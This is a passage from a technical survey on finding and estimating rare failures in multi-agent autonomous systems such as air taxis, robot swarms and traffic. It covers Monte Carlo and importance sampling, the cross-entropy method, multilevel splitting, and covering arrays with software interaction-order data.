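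Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, placed 10 to 60 electric air taxis in a sector of fixed size. With 10 aircraft, 87% began their cruise with no detected conflict. If pairs of aircraft conflict independently, the share for 60 aircraft should be $0.87^{59/9}$, or about 40%, and Zongo and Wei measured 38%. The pairwise model therefore works well for conflicts that exist before any aircraft has manoeuvred. The aircraft then used an avoidance algorithm, and no near mid-air collisions occurred at any density. Adding aircraft therefore made failures much more common if a conflict counts as a failure, but a tester looking for near collisions would have found none.

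#### Avoidance in crowded spaces

Avoidance can also create conflicts. An aircraft that turns away from one neighbour flies through airspace it would not otherwise have entered, and may meet another aircraft there. Sunil and colleagues estimated in 2017 that avoidance raises the number of conflicts by a fraction

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\max}-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the traffic density and $\rho_{\max}$ is the density at which chain reactions would grow without limit. At half of $\rho_{\max}$ there are twice as many conflicts as without avoidance, and at 90% there are ten times as many. These are still only predicted losses of separation, so the number of actual collisions may be much lower than without avoidance.

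They checked the formula with 25 to 1,000 aircraft. Its estimate of $\rho_{\max}$ was accurate under two of three settings, but it was almost 53% too low when they doubled the required separation. One reason was that aircraft pushed each other out of the simulated sector, and the simulator then deleted them before they could cause further conflicts.

Failures can increase sharply when agents run out of room to avoid each other. Shrestha and colleagues simulated robots moving towards a light in an arena of 0.64 square metres. Over 9,000 steps, there was about one contact between robots in a group of 25, 420 in a group of 50 and 36,500 in a group of 100. Doubling the group from 50 to 100 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but contacts increased 87-fold. On average, there was one contact every 9,000 steps with 25 robots, one every 21 steps with 50, and four per step with 100.

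Crowding can also make some failures less likely. Lane changes are a common cause of motorway collisions, but according to *Highway traffic data* (2019), lane changes become more frequent only up to about 10 to 12 vehicles per kilometre per lane. Beyond that density, adding cars may not bring the next lane-change collision sooner, but it may cause traffic jams. *Single file motion of robot swarms* (2024) reports that in experiments with real robots driving in single file, the length of jams and the number of robots in them rose sharply above a certain density. If testers count a jam as a failure, crowding brings it sooner, but it may delay high-speed collisions because the robots are moving slowly.

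#### Agents that behave alike

Agents with the same software or the same goal do not behave independently, so the effect of adding agents depends on what they are all trying to do. When Shrestha and colleagues had 100 robots circle a light instead of approaching it, contacts fell from about 36,500 to 350. Robots that circle in the same direction seldom meet head-on. With ten robots, neither task produced any contacts, but robots without a light to follow had 25. These robots were further apart on average, but each chose its own heading.

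Correlation can delay the first failure without changing the average number of failures. Suppose ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair collides once per 1,000 hours on average. If the pairs are independent, the first collision takes about 22 hours on average. But a shared fault might make all 45 pairs collide at once. The average number of collisions per hour would be the same, but the first would take 1,000 hours on average.

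When a failure requires every agent to fail at once, correlation between the agents brings the first failure sooner. Suppose ten drones with independent radios all lose contact at once every 10 billion hours on average. If a faulty software update also disables every radio once in 10,000 hours on average, the expected wait is at most 10,000 hours, however many drones there are.

### A more fragile system or a better search?

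When a guided search finds failures more often in larger groups, the search may be handling the added agents well, or the system may simply be failing more often by itself. Monte Carlo sampling can separate these explanations if it uses the same system, number of agents, starting positions and run length as the guided search. The share of Monte Carlo runs that fail shows how fragile the system is in ordinary conditions. Dividing the share of guided runs that fail by this baseline shows how much the search adds.

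Suppose each run lasts one simulated hour and each pair collides once per 1,000 hours. The table's Monte Carlo figures follow from the pairwise model, and its guided-search figures are invented.

| Agents | Monte Carlo find rate | Guided search find rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 44% | 10 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 100% | 1.01 |

The guided search finds failures in almost nine times as many runs with ten agents as with two, but its advantage over random sampling drops from 50-fold to 10-fold. With 100 agents, almost every run fails anyway, so the test cannot show whether the search is effective. Testers can make the comparison informative again by using shorter runs or a stricter definition of failure. They should also count the runs that a learned adversary uses for training, because Monte Carlo sampling requires no training.

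A falling find rate can be just as misleading. If a failure requires all the agents, a search may find it less often in larger groups and still far outperform random (Monte Carlo) sampling. The random baseline is then hard to measure, because sampling may never produce a failure.

Dividing by the number of pairs helps show whether the system itself is performing worse. *An Empirically grounded Agent Based simulator for the Air Traffic Management* (2016) similarly divides conflict counts by the square of the number of aircraft to compare traffic levels. In the robot simulations, contacts per pair rose from 0.003 with 25 robots to 0.34 with 50 and 7.4 with 100. This rate would have stayed the same if contacts had increased only because there were more pairs.

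Testers can measure how much the system under test contributes to failures by running the same traffic with a different controller. In 2017, Sunil and colleagues simulated every traffic scenario with avoidance switched on and again with it switched off, keeping the aircraft's entry times and planned routes the same, so the difference in conflicts was due to the avoidance manoeuvres. Testers need to repeat such comparisons at each group size, because the ranking of controllers can change as the group grows. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, one controller had 5 contacts between robots in a group of 25, while another had 67. With 100 robots, the first had about 117,000 and the second about 91,000.

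Testers can separate the effect of a larger search space from the effect of crowding by keeping the number of agents constant and changing only how many of them the search perturbs. With ten cars on the road, for example, perturbing five instead of one gives the search more choices without making the road busier. Each number of perturbed cars still needs its own Monte Carlo baseline, since a driver who behaves randomly may cause more failures than the fixed driver model did.

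## How many runs are needed to estimate the failure probability?

If each run fails with probability $p$, Monte Carlo sampling takes $1/p$ runs on average to produce the first failure. After that many runs, there is still about a 37% chance that testers have seen none.

Estimating the rate takes longer. Testers divide the number of failures by the number of runs, $n$. The standard deviation of this estimate, relative to $p$, is

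$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

when $p$ is small. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2026), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, give the example of a failure with a probability of one in 10 million, which takes about a billion runs at this accuracy. At 30 seconds per run, one machine would need 950 years.

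The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so it affects the number of runs only through $p$. The effect is very large for failures that occur only if every agent contributes. If all $N$ other drivers must brake hard at one particular moment, and each does so independently with probability 0.01, then $p = 0.01^N$, and each added driver multiplies the number of runs needed by 100.

The failure probability can also shrink exponentially with the number of agents when a failure needs only a fixed share of them. Suppose each driver independently changes lanes in half of all runs, and the road jams if at least 90% of drivers do so in the same run. This happens in 1.1% of runs with 10 drivers, 0.02% with 20 drivers, and about $1.5 \times 10^{-15}$% with 100 drivers. Estimating these probabilities with a 10% relative error takes about 9,300, 500,000 and $6.5 \times 10^{18}$ runs, respectively.

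### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate. Let $f(x)$ be the ordinary probability of a run's disturbances $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the probability with which testers sample them. Each run gets the weight $w(x) = f(x)/g(x)$, and the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}].$$

The importance sampling estimate has an average of exactly $p$ as long as $g$ can produce every failing run. Suppose a crash requires four drivers to brake hard, and each normally does so with probability 0.01. If testers raise that probability to 0.5, one run in 16 will end in a crash, and each crash will have a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^4 = 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Multiplying this weight by 1/16 gives the correct probability of $10^{-8}$. About 1,500 runs are enough for a 10% relative error, compared with 10 billion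 for Monte Carlo sampling.

The ideal $g$ is the failure distribution, $f_A(x) = f(x)/p$ for every $x$ that fails, which produces only failing runs, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. Every run would have a weight of $p$, so a single run would give the answer. Testers cannot use the failure distribution directly because computing the weights requires $p$, the probability they are trying to estimate. They have to approximate it, and the number of runs needed depends on how good the approximation is.

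### The exp(D) theorem

The relevant measure of the gap between the failure distribution and the sampling distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{f_A}\!\left[\log \frac{f_A(x)}{g(x)}\right],$$

which is the average, over failing runs in their ordinary proportions, of the logarithm of $r(x) = f_A(x)/g(x)$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that about $\exp(D)$ runs are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that $\log r$ stays close to its average.

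Their theorem has two halves. With $n = \exp(D+t)$ runs, the average relative error is at most

$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P(\log r > D + t/2)}.$$

With only $n = \exp(D-t)$ runs, the chance that the estimate reaches even half of $p$ is at most

$$e^{-t/2} + 2P(\log r \le D - t/2).$$

Both probabilities are over failing runs drawn from $f_A$. If $\log r$ varies little between these runs, both bounds become small once $t$ exceeds that variation.

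The reason is that $g$ produces a typical failing run about $\exp(D)$ times less often than $f_A$ does. With far fewer than $\exp(D)$ runs, testers probably see none of the typical failures. They may see others that $g$ produces more often, but these have low weights, so the estimate is usually too low.

Sampling from ordinary behaviour means setting $g = f$. Then $r = 1/p$ for every failing run, so $D = \log(1/p)$ and $\exp(D) = 1/p$, the same as for Monte Carlo sampling. When each of the four drivers brakes with probability 0.5, the only failing combination has probability 1/16 under $g$, so $\exp(D) = 16$. The estimate starts to be usable at roughly 16 runs, but reducing the error to 10% still takes the 1,500 runs calculated above.

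*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces "about $\exp(D)$" with an exact condition. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the relative error tends to zero if and only if $r/n$ tends to zero for failing runs drawn from $f_A$. The exact condition matters when a few kinds of failure are much harder to reach than others, because the average of $\log r$ can then be misleading.

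### How the cost adds up over agents

If the agents behave independently of one another, both in failures and under the sampling distribution, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. The divergence is then a sum with one term per agent:

$$D = D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_N, \qquad \exp(D) = \exp(D_1) \times \exp(D_2) \times \dots \times \exp(D_N).$$

If every agent has the same mismatch, each added agent multiplies the number of runs by the same factor, which is exponential growth.

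Suppose each agent's disturbance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and its mean in failures is $m$ standard deviations from its mean under $g$. Each agent then contributes $m^2/2$ to $D$. When $m = 1$, the number of runs needed is $\exp(N/2)$, which is 148 for 10 agents and 72 billion for 50. At 30 seconds per run, that takes 74 minutes for 10 agents and 68,000 years for 50.

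| Mismatch per agent | exp(D), 10 agents | exp(D), 50 agents | exp(D), 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 148 | 72 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 3.5 | 518 | 268,000 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The standard deviation of $\log r$ is $m\sqrt{N}$. For 50 agents with a mismatch of one, that is about 7, which corresponds to a factor of about 1,200 in the number of runs. To be safe, testers would need more than 72 billion runs.

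The table also shows that the sampling distribution's mismatch per agent must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ to keep $D$ constant as agents are added. A sampling distribution that is good enough for 10 agents may therefore be useless for 100, even if the mismatch per agent is the same.

Agents that behave normally in failures add nothing to $D$ if testers leave their probabilities unchanged. Sanz-Alonso (2016) explains in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that the difficulty in high dimensions comes from distributions tending to move apart as dimensions are added, not from high dimension itself. If a failure depends on two of 50 drivers and testers shift all 50 by one standard deviation, the 48 irrelevant drivers add 24 to $D$ and multiply the number of runs needed by 26 billion. Making all the traffic more aggressive is therefore a poor way to estimate a failure probability,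 though it might find a failure quickly.

Adding time steps makes estimation harder in the same way as adding agents. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) observed that existing methods did not scale to long runs with many possible states. They proposed an adaptive method whose sampling probabilities depend on the simulator's current state.

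#### When agents depend on one another

Matching each agent's behaviour in failures separately may not be enough. Suppose 20 drivers each choose the left or right lane with equal probability, and a failure occurs if all of them choose the same one. The failure probability is 1 in 524,288. In failures, each driver still chooses left half the time, so the ordinary probabilities already match each driver's behaviour. But all the drivers make the same choice in a failure, and $\exp(D)$ is 524,288 when $g$ uses the ordinary probabilities. When $g$ treats agents as independent, $D$ is the sum of one term per agent plus a term for the dependence between agents in failures.

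Testers might instead make every driver choose left with probability 0.99. About 82% of runs would then fail, all with the same weight, and 1,000 runs would appear to give an error of 1.5%. But the estimate would be half the true probability, because it would leave out the case where everyone chooses right, which this $g$ produces once in $10^{40}$ runs. Testers can fix this by making the drivers favour the left lane in half the runs and the right lane in the other half, but only if they know that both kinds of failure exist.

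Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warned in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose methods can underestimate failure probabilities in this way without standard checks detecting it. Chatterjee and Diaconis show why the usual check, estimating the variance from the sampled runs, is unreliable. In one of their examples, each sample consists of 100 independent two-way choices, and one option in each choice has probability 0.5 under the sampling distribution and 0.7 under the target. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a million samples, even where the actual error was large, because the samples that would have raised the estimate had not yet been drawn.

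They suggest measuring the largest single weight as a share of the total weight, averaged over repeated experiments. If this share is well below, say, 1%, the sample is probably large enough. The check works in their examples, but they also construct a case where it fails. It would also fail in the lane example, because all the failures that testers see have equal weights.

### The cross-entropy method

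Adaptive methods use early runs to choose a better sampling distribution for later ones. The cross-entropy method chooses the distribution with the smallest $D$ within some family, usually Gaussian distributions. It can start without any failures because it works towards them through easier targets:

1. Sample runs from the current distribution, which at first is ordinary behaviour.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure, and set a provisional threshold that the closest 5–10% pass.
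3. Weight the passing runs by $f/g$, calculate their mean and covariance (how much the disturbances vary, separately and together), and use these for the next distribution.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure, then estimate $p$ from new runs.

Beh, Morio and Simatos report that the standard version works well for up to about 10 disturbances per run and then quickly deteriorates. Four drivers, each with one acceleration at each of 20 steps, have 80 disturbances, so the covariance matrix has 3,240 separate entries to estimate.

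Part of the problem is that a few runs can carry almost all the weight, so the next mean and covariance depend on very little data. Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, call this likelihood-ratio degeneracy. It can happen even when the means agree, because samples from high-dimensional Gaussian distributions concentrate in a thin shell, as Gao and Karniadakis (2025) note in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*. With 80 disturbances, a run drawn from ordinary behaviour almost always lies about 9 standard deviations from the centre. If the sampling distribution has the same mean but is 50% too wide in every direction, its runs lie about 13 away, the two shells barely overlap, and $\exp(D)$ is about 27,000.

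#### A threshold for the number of learning runs

Let $d$ be the number of disturbances in a run, and let $\lambda$ be the smallest variance of the sampling distribution in any direction, scaled so that the ordinary variance is 1. Beh, Morio and Simatos prove that step 3 always estimates the covariance accurately with well over $d^{1/\lambda}$ runs, and that in some cases well under that number is too few. For a fixed $\lambda$, this threshold grows polynomially with $d$, but the power can be large. With 80 disturbances, the threshold is 6,400 runs if $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.3 billion if $\lambda = 0.2$.

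The proof assumes that failure depends on a limited number of weighted sums of the disturbances, however many disturbances there are. It also assumes that the sampling distribution is Gaussian, with an unusual spread in only a limited number of directions, and that $p$ does not approach zero as $d$ grows. The last assumption rules out failures that become exponentially rarer with every added agent, a case that Beh, Morio and Simatos consider essentially unknown.

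They also tested failures with probabilities between $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ and $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$. In the simplest test, a failure occurred when 100 independent disturbances added up to at least 50, which required an average deviation of at least half a standard deviation. The standard method performed very poorly on this test and did not converge on two others with 334 disturbances. A version that adjusted the spread only in the direction of the current mean gave satisfactory results on the first test and on one of the two harder ones. It used 5,000 or 10,000 runs per round for learning and 2,000 for the final estimate. Monte Carlo sampling would need about 340 million runs to estimate the failure probability in the first test to within 10%.

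#### Covariance collapse

Beh, Flayac and colleagues study a system with Gaussian disturbances that fails when one weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can make failures arbitrarily rare. As the threshold rises, $D$ for the best Gaussian sampling distribution approaches $\tfrac12\log(2\pi/e)$, or about 0.42. This makes $\exp(D)$ about 1.5, regardless of how rare the failure is or how many disturbances there are. It is an open question whether similar results hold for failure regions with other shapes.

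To get this result, testers have to know which weighted sum matters, and small errors increase $\exp(D)$ more as failures become rarer. If the learned direction is 26 degrees off, then by their formula $\exp(D)$ is multiplied by at least 13 for a threshold of five standard deviations and by at least 16,000 for ten.

The distribution with the smallest $D$ can also be too narrow. Rare failures tend to lie just beyond the threshold, so their variance in that direction is small. For a threshold five standard deviations from the mean, it is about 0.03, compared with an ordinary variance of 1. A Gaussian fitted to these failures becomes equally narrow, which Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) call covariance collapse in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. It then produces the more extreme failures so rarely that their weights are enormous, and the variance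 of the estimate can be infinite.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues prove that the variance is finite if every Gaussian component of the sampling distribution has more than half the ordinary variance in every direction. But a finite variance can still be far too large for a realistic number of runs, and a distribution widened to meet this condition no longer has the smallest $D$. They conjecture that once testers can do enough runs for Monte Carlo sampling to work, it may converge faster than sampling from the Gaussian distribution with the smallest $D$.

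#### Using the most likely failure

Another approach is to find the most likely failure and centre the sampling distribution on it. AST looks for this failure, so its result could serve as a starting point. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, prove that with this shift, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy still grows as failures become rarer, but very slowly. It roughly doubles when $\log(1/p)$ quadruples, for instance when $p$ falls from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-24}$. When they also adjust the sampling distribution to the shape of the boundary between passing and failing runs, the number of runs needed stays bounded as failures become rarer. Their experiments include a wave equation with thousands of random inputs.

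The proofs keep the number of inputs fixed while the failure becomes rarer, so they do not show how the number of runs needed grows with the number of agents. They also require a smooth boundary, a single most likely failure that dominates all others, and gradients, which describe how a small change in each disturbance affects the outcome. A black-box simulator does not provide gradients. If AST has found only a locally most likely failure, shifting the sampling towards it can make the estimate worse than one from Monte Carlo sampling.

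### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, avoids fitting a distribution. Testers choose a series of levels that lead towards failure, such as miss distances of 20, 10, 5 and 0 metres. They run ordinary simulations, keep those that reach the first level, and generate more runs like them. They then keep those that reach the second level, and so on. If $F_l$ means reaching level $l$ and there are $L$ levels, the failure probability is the product

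$$p = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \dots \times P(F_L \mid F_{L-1}).$$

If one run in ten passes each level, estimating a failure probability of $p = 10^{-8}$ takes eight levels. The number of levels grows with $\log(1/p)$, as *SCARCE* (2026) explains, while the number of runs needed for Monte Carlo sampling grows with $1/p$. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025), which applies the method to power grids, recommends at least 1,000 runs per level.

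This can turn exponential growth into polynomial growth. When all $N$ drivers must brake hard with probability 0.01 each, $\log(1/p)$ is proportional to $N$, and each driver adds two levels. The number of runs per level must also rise, because errors accumulate. If the levels are independent and each has $n_L$ runs, the squared relative error is about

$$\frac{L(1-0.1)}{0.1\,n_L} = \frac{9L}{n_L}.$$

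Reaching a 10% error then takes $900L$ runs per level, or $900L^2$ in total. That is about 58,000 runs for four drivers and 9 million for 50. Monte Carlo sampling would take $10^{10}$ runs for four drivers and $10^{102}$ for 50.

These figures assume that testers can draw new, independent runs from among all those that reach a level. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) make the same assumption in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, where they prove that the adaptive version, which uses the runs to choose its levels, gives the correct probability on average. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), the adaptive version's estimate has the same variance with many runs as an estimate using the best fixed levels.

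In practice, testers copy a run that reached the level, change some of its disturbances, and simulate it again to check that it still reaches the level. They accept or reject changes in a way that preserves the ordinary probabilities. The copies resemble their originals, so they provide less information than independent runs, and testers may need many rounds of changes to make them different enough. If the runs that reach a level fall into separate groups, small changes may never lead from one group to another. The method can then lose a whole type of failure at an early level.

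The method also needs a score that tracks progress towards failure. With only "pass" or "fail", there are no intermediate levels, and the method reduces to Monte Carlo sampling. Distance is an even worse score in the earlier merging example, because each car's manoeuvre by itself increases it. Selecting the runs with the smallest distances would therefore discard those that are halfway to the collision.

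### What it costs to learn a sampling distribution

Importance sampling avoids exponential growth in the number of runs only if $D$ grows more slowly than the number of agents, $N$. For the number of runs to grow polynomially, $D$ must grow no faster than a multiple of $\log N$. The sampling distribution must therefore already be close to the failure distribution, and the runs used to learn the sampling distribution count toward the total.

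Learning can be cheap if testers already know the form of the failure distribution and have examples of failures. Suppose the agents are independent and Gaussian in failures, with known variances and unknown means. With $k$ representative failing runs, the error in each mean is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations, so

$$D \approx \frac{N}{2k}.$$

As many failing runs as agents are enough to bring $D$ down to about 0.5. For 50 agents, that is 50 failures.

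Those failures are hard to obtain, which Lorek and colleagues call the cold-start problem. Monte Carlo sampling takes $50/p$ runs to produce 50 of them, and failures found by an adversary are not representative. Lorek and colleagues therefore search for failures first, by moving the sampling distribution towards failure through intermediate levels without using weights. They then fit the distribution with weights.

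If testers do not know the form of the distribution, they need far more examples to learn it. Kernel density estimation, a general method, places a small bump of probability around each example and adds the bumps up. For a smooth distribution over $d$ disturbances, its squared error typically shrinks as $k^{-4/(4+d)}$ with $k$ examples. The number of examples needed to learn the distribution therefore grows exponentially with $d$, even if the number of runs needed to estimate the failure probability no longer does. Reducing the squared error tenfold takes 100 times as many examples with four disturbances, a million times as many with 20, and $10^{21}$ times as many with 80.

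Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, derive error bounds with one part for the learned distribution and one for the final estimate. Their analysis takes the learning examples as given, so it doesn't count the runs needed to find them. They also analyse a safeguard in which testers take a fixed share of runs from a second distribution that is not learned. If 10% of runs use ordinary probabilities, no weight can exceed 10. Failures that the learned distribution misses then turn up at a tenth of their Monte Carlo rate, which is still very low if they are rare.

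In 2021, Arief and colleagues proposed estimating an upper bound on $p$ instead of $p$ itself. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. If the network is inaccurate, the bound is too high but still valid. They aim for a number of runs that grows polynomially with $\log(1/p)$, which would mean polynomially with $N$ when a failure requires every agent to deviate. The region is guaranteed to contain every failure only if failures are monotone, meaning that making any disturbance in a failing run more extreme never prevents the failure. Traffic can violate this condition, since a driver who brakes harder may open a gap that prevents the collision.

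## How much is saved if a failure needs only a few agents?

If two of twenty drivers can cause a collision while the other eighteen drive normally, testers can find it by trying every pair of drivers instead of all 8.0 × 10¹⁶ joint disturbances.

The interaction order of a failure, $m$, is the smallest number of agents that must behave in particular ways together for it to occur. Among $N$ perturbed agents there are $\binom{N}{m}$ groups of that size, and each group has $k^m$ combinations of disturbances. For disturbances at a single step, checking every group therefore takes at most

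$$\binom{N}{m} k^m$$

runs. With 20 drivers, seven options each and $m = 2$, this is 190 × 49 = 9,310 runs. At 30 seconds per run, one machine needs just over three days, compared with 76 billion years for all the joint disturbances. Some of these runs are repeats. If normal driving is one of the seven options, only 6,961 are different.

For a fixed $m$, the number of runs is polynomial in $N$, because $\binom{N}{m}$ is never more than $N^m/m!$. Going from 20 drivers to 40 raises the number of runs needed to check every pair about fourfold, to 38,220. Raising $m$ increases the number much faster. With 20 drivers, checking every group of three takes 391,020 runs, every group of four takes 11.6 million, and every group of six takes 4.6 billion, or more than 4,000 years on one machine. Testers can reduce the number of runs further by checking only the pairs they expect to be influential, as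 some drone tests do, or by letting only one agent act per step.

### Covering arrays

A run with 20 perturbed drivers contains 190 pairs, so checking only one pair per run wastes most of the run. Software testers use this fact to build covering arrays, which are lists of tests in which every combination of values for any $m$ factors appears at least once. A factor is anything the testers can set, such as a computer's operating system or, here, one driver's disturbance.

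Suppose three drivers can each keep a steady speed or brake. There are eight joint disturbances, but four runs contain every combination for every pair:

| Run | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| 2 | Steady | Brakes | Brakes |
| 3 | Brakes | Steady | Brakes |
| 4 | Brakes | Brakes | Steady |

The same method works for more drivers. Nobody brakes in the first run. Each driver brakes in slightly more than half of the remaining runs, and no two drivers brake in exactly the same ones. Any two drivers brake together at least once, because two sets that each contain more than half of these runs must overlap. Each also brakes at least once without the other, because the sets are the same size but not identical. Ten sets of three can be chosen from five remaining runs, so six runs in total are enough for ten drivers. Eight runs are enough for 35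 drivers, and ten for 126. Every two extra runs more than triple the number of drivers, so the number of runs grows with the logarithm of $N$.

The standard example for groups of three comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A word processor has ten text effects, such as bold and italic, which can each be on or off. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests, but *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) covers every combination of settings for any three effects in 13. For ten factors with four values each, 151 tests cover every combination of three, whereas randomly chosen tests need more than 900.

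They give the number of tests as proportional to $k^m \log N$. A counting argument explains this formula. If testers choose $n$ runs at random, with all options equally likely, the average number of combinations that never appear is

$$\binom{N}{m} k^m \left(1 - \frac{1}{k^m}\right)^n.$$

Once this average falls below one, at least one possible list of $n$ runs must contain every combination. That happens when $n$ is about $k^m \ln\!\left[\binom{N}{m} k^m\right]$, and for a fixed $m$ the logarithm grows only as $\log N$. No list can have fewer than $k^m$ runs, since even a single group of agents needs that many. For 20 drivers with seven options each, the limits are:

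| Interaction order | Combinations to cover | Runs needed, at least | Runs needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,310 | 49 | 444 |
| 3 | 391,020 | 343 | 4,411 |
| 4 | 11.6 million | 2,401 | 39,100 |
| 6 | 4.6 billion | 117,649 | 2.6 million |

Software for building covering arrays produces fewer tests than the upper limit. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, cite a tool that covers all pairs for 20 inputs with ten values each in 180 tests. Testers could use the same list for the 20 drivers by replacing the three surplus values with any of the seven options. The runs would take 90 minutes. With five values per factor, Bryce, Lei and colleagues put the number of tests as low as 45.

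Most of the saving comes from the low interaction order, which also helps a random search. If two particular actions always cause a failure, whatever the other drivers do, then one in 49 joint disturbances fails. A search that picks all options with equal probability finds such a failure after 49 runs on average, regardless of $N$. The covering array is guaranteed to find it, while 180 random runs would miss it about 2.4% of the time. Monte Carlo sampling from ordinary traffic needs far more runs if the two actions are rare there.

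### How many factors trigger software failures?

Most of the evidence that failures have low interaction orders comes from ordinary software. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions had to hold for each failure to occur. For example, if a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two. The 2010 NIST guide combines their results with other studies. The table gives the percentage of failures that testers could trigger with at most the stated number of factors.

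| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

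The NASA figures come from 329 error reports on a system for storing and analysing scientific data. The medical figures come from 15 years of product recalls, but only 109 of the 342 recalls involving software gave enough detail to count the conditions. Some bug reports for the browser and server left it unclear whether a condition mattered. Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* that researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance study.

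According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in 2025, nobody has since found a failure that needs more than six factors. But failure reports cover only what somebody has encountered. A fault that needs ten unusual conditions at once could go unnoticed for as long as the software is in use. Some code does depend on that many variables. The 2010 guide examines 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, the points where a program chooses what to do next. About 94% depend on one or two variables, but 19 statements depend on more than six, including one that depends on 19 variables.

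Kuhn and colleagues also suggest in the guide that failures may need more factors once developers have fixed the simple ones. The 2004 data do not show this pattern. Failures in medical devices already on the market needed fewer factors than failures in the browser, server and database, which were still in development.

### Evidence from autonomous systems

The planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe decided what the spacecraft should do without human help. According to the 2004 paper, tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the known bugs that produced incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of the known bugs in the planning engine and its interfaces.

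One explanation for low interaction orders is weaker for neural networks. In ordinary software, few branching statements combine many variables, so few failures should depend on many variables. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* points out that a neural network's behaviour depends on connections it forms during training. Counting variables in branching statements therefore reveals little about that behaviour.

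In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake. Their simulated scenarios contained one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. They varied factors such as starting positions, speeds and accelerations, and distinguished five types of crash, such as hitting the vehicle in front or hitting the first pedestrian from the side.

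For the first prototype, 978 tests that covered all pairs of factors produced four of the five types, but not the collision with the vehicle in front. A set of 21,418 tests that covered all groups of three produced all five, but that collision occurred in only two tests. Those two tests do not prove that three factors are enough to cause the crash, because each test also contains larger combinations. For the second prototype, the 978 tests produced all five types.

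Klück and colleagues also ran ten sets of roughly 1,000 tests with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the tests that came closest to a crash. On the first prototype, it produced about five times as many crashes as the pairwise tests, but only two of the ten sets included the type of crash the pairwise tests had missed. On the second prototype, none of its ten sets included a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, though the pairwise tests produced one. So a guided search can find more failures but still miss a kind that systematic coverage finds.

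Pairwise tests can find many problems in driving software. *ComOpT* (2021) used them to choose 15 types of scenario for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Of the first 45 scenarios, 39 caused problems, but only five of these were safety-critical. After further changes to the scenarios, 130 out of 273 were safety-critical. These figures do not show how many failures the pairwise selection missed. *WM-Cov* (2026), a more recent method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, also measures coverage of only single features and pairs.

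These studies count the factors a failure needs, not the agents, and several factors can belong to one agent. NIST cites a fatal crash of a car in automated mode that involved four factors but only one other vehicle: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Conversely, a failure may need one factor but many agents if a single setting makes all the traffic more aggressive.

### Behaviour over time

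A covering array normally treats each factor as a setting that stays fixed during a test. Drivers can change their behaviour at every step, so over 20 steps each has 7²⁰ possible sequences of disturbances. For groups of $m$ drivers over $T$ steps, the number of combinations is

$$\binom{N}{m} k^{mT}.$$

For pairs among 20 drivers, that is 1.2 × 10³⁶. The number still grows polynomially with the number of drivers, but it is far too high from the start.

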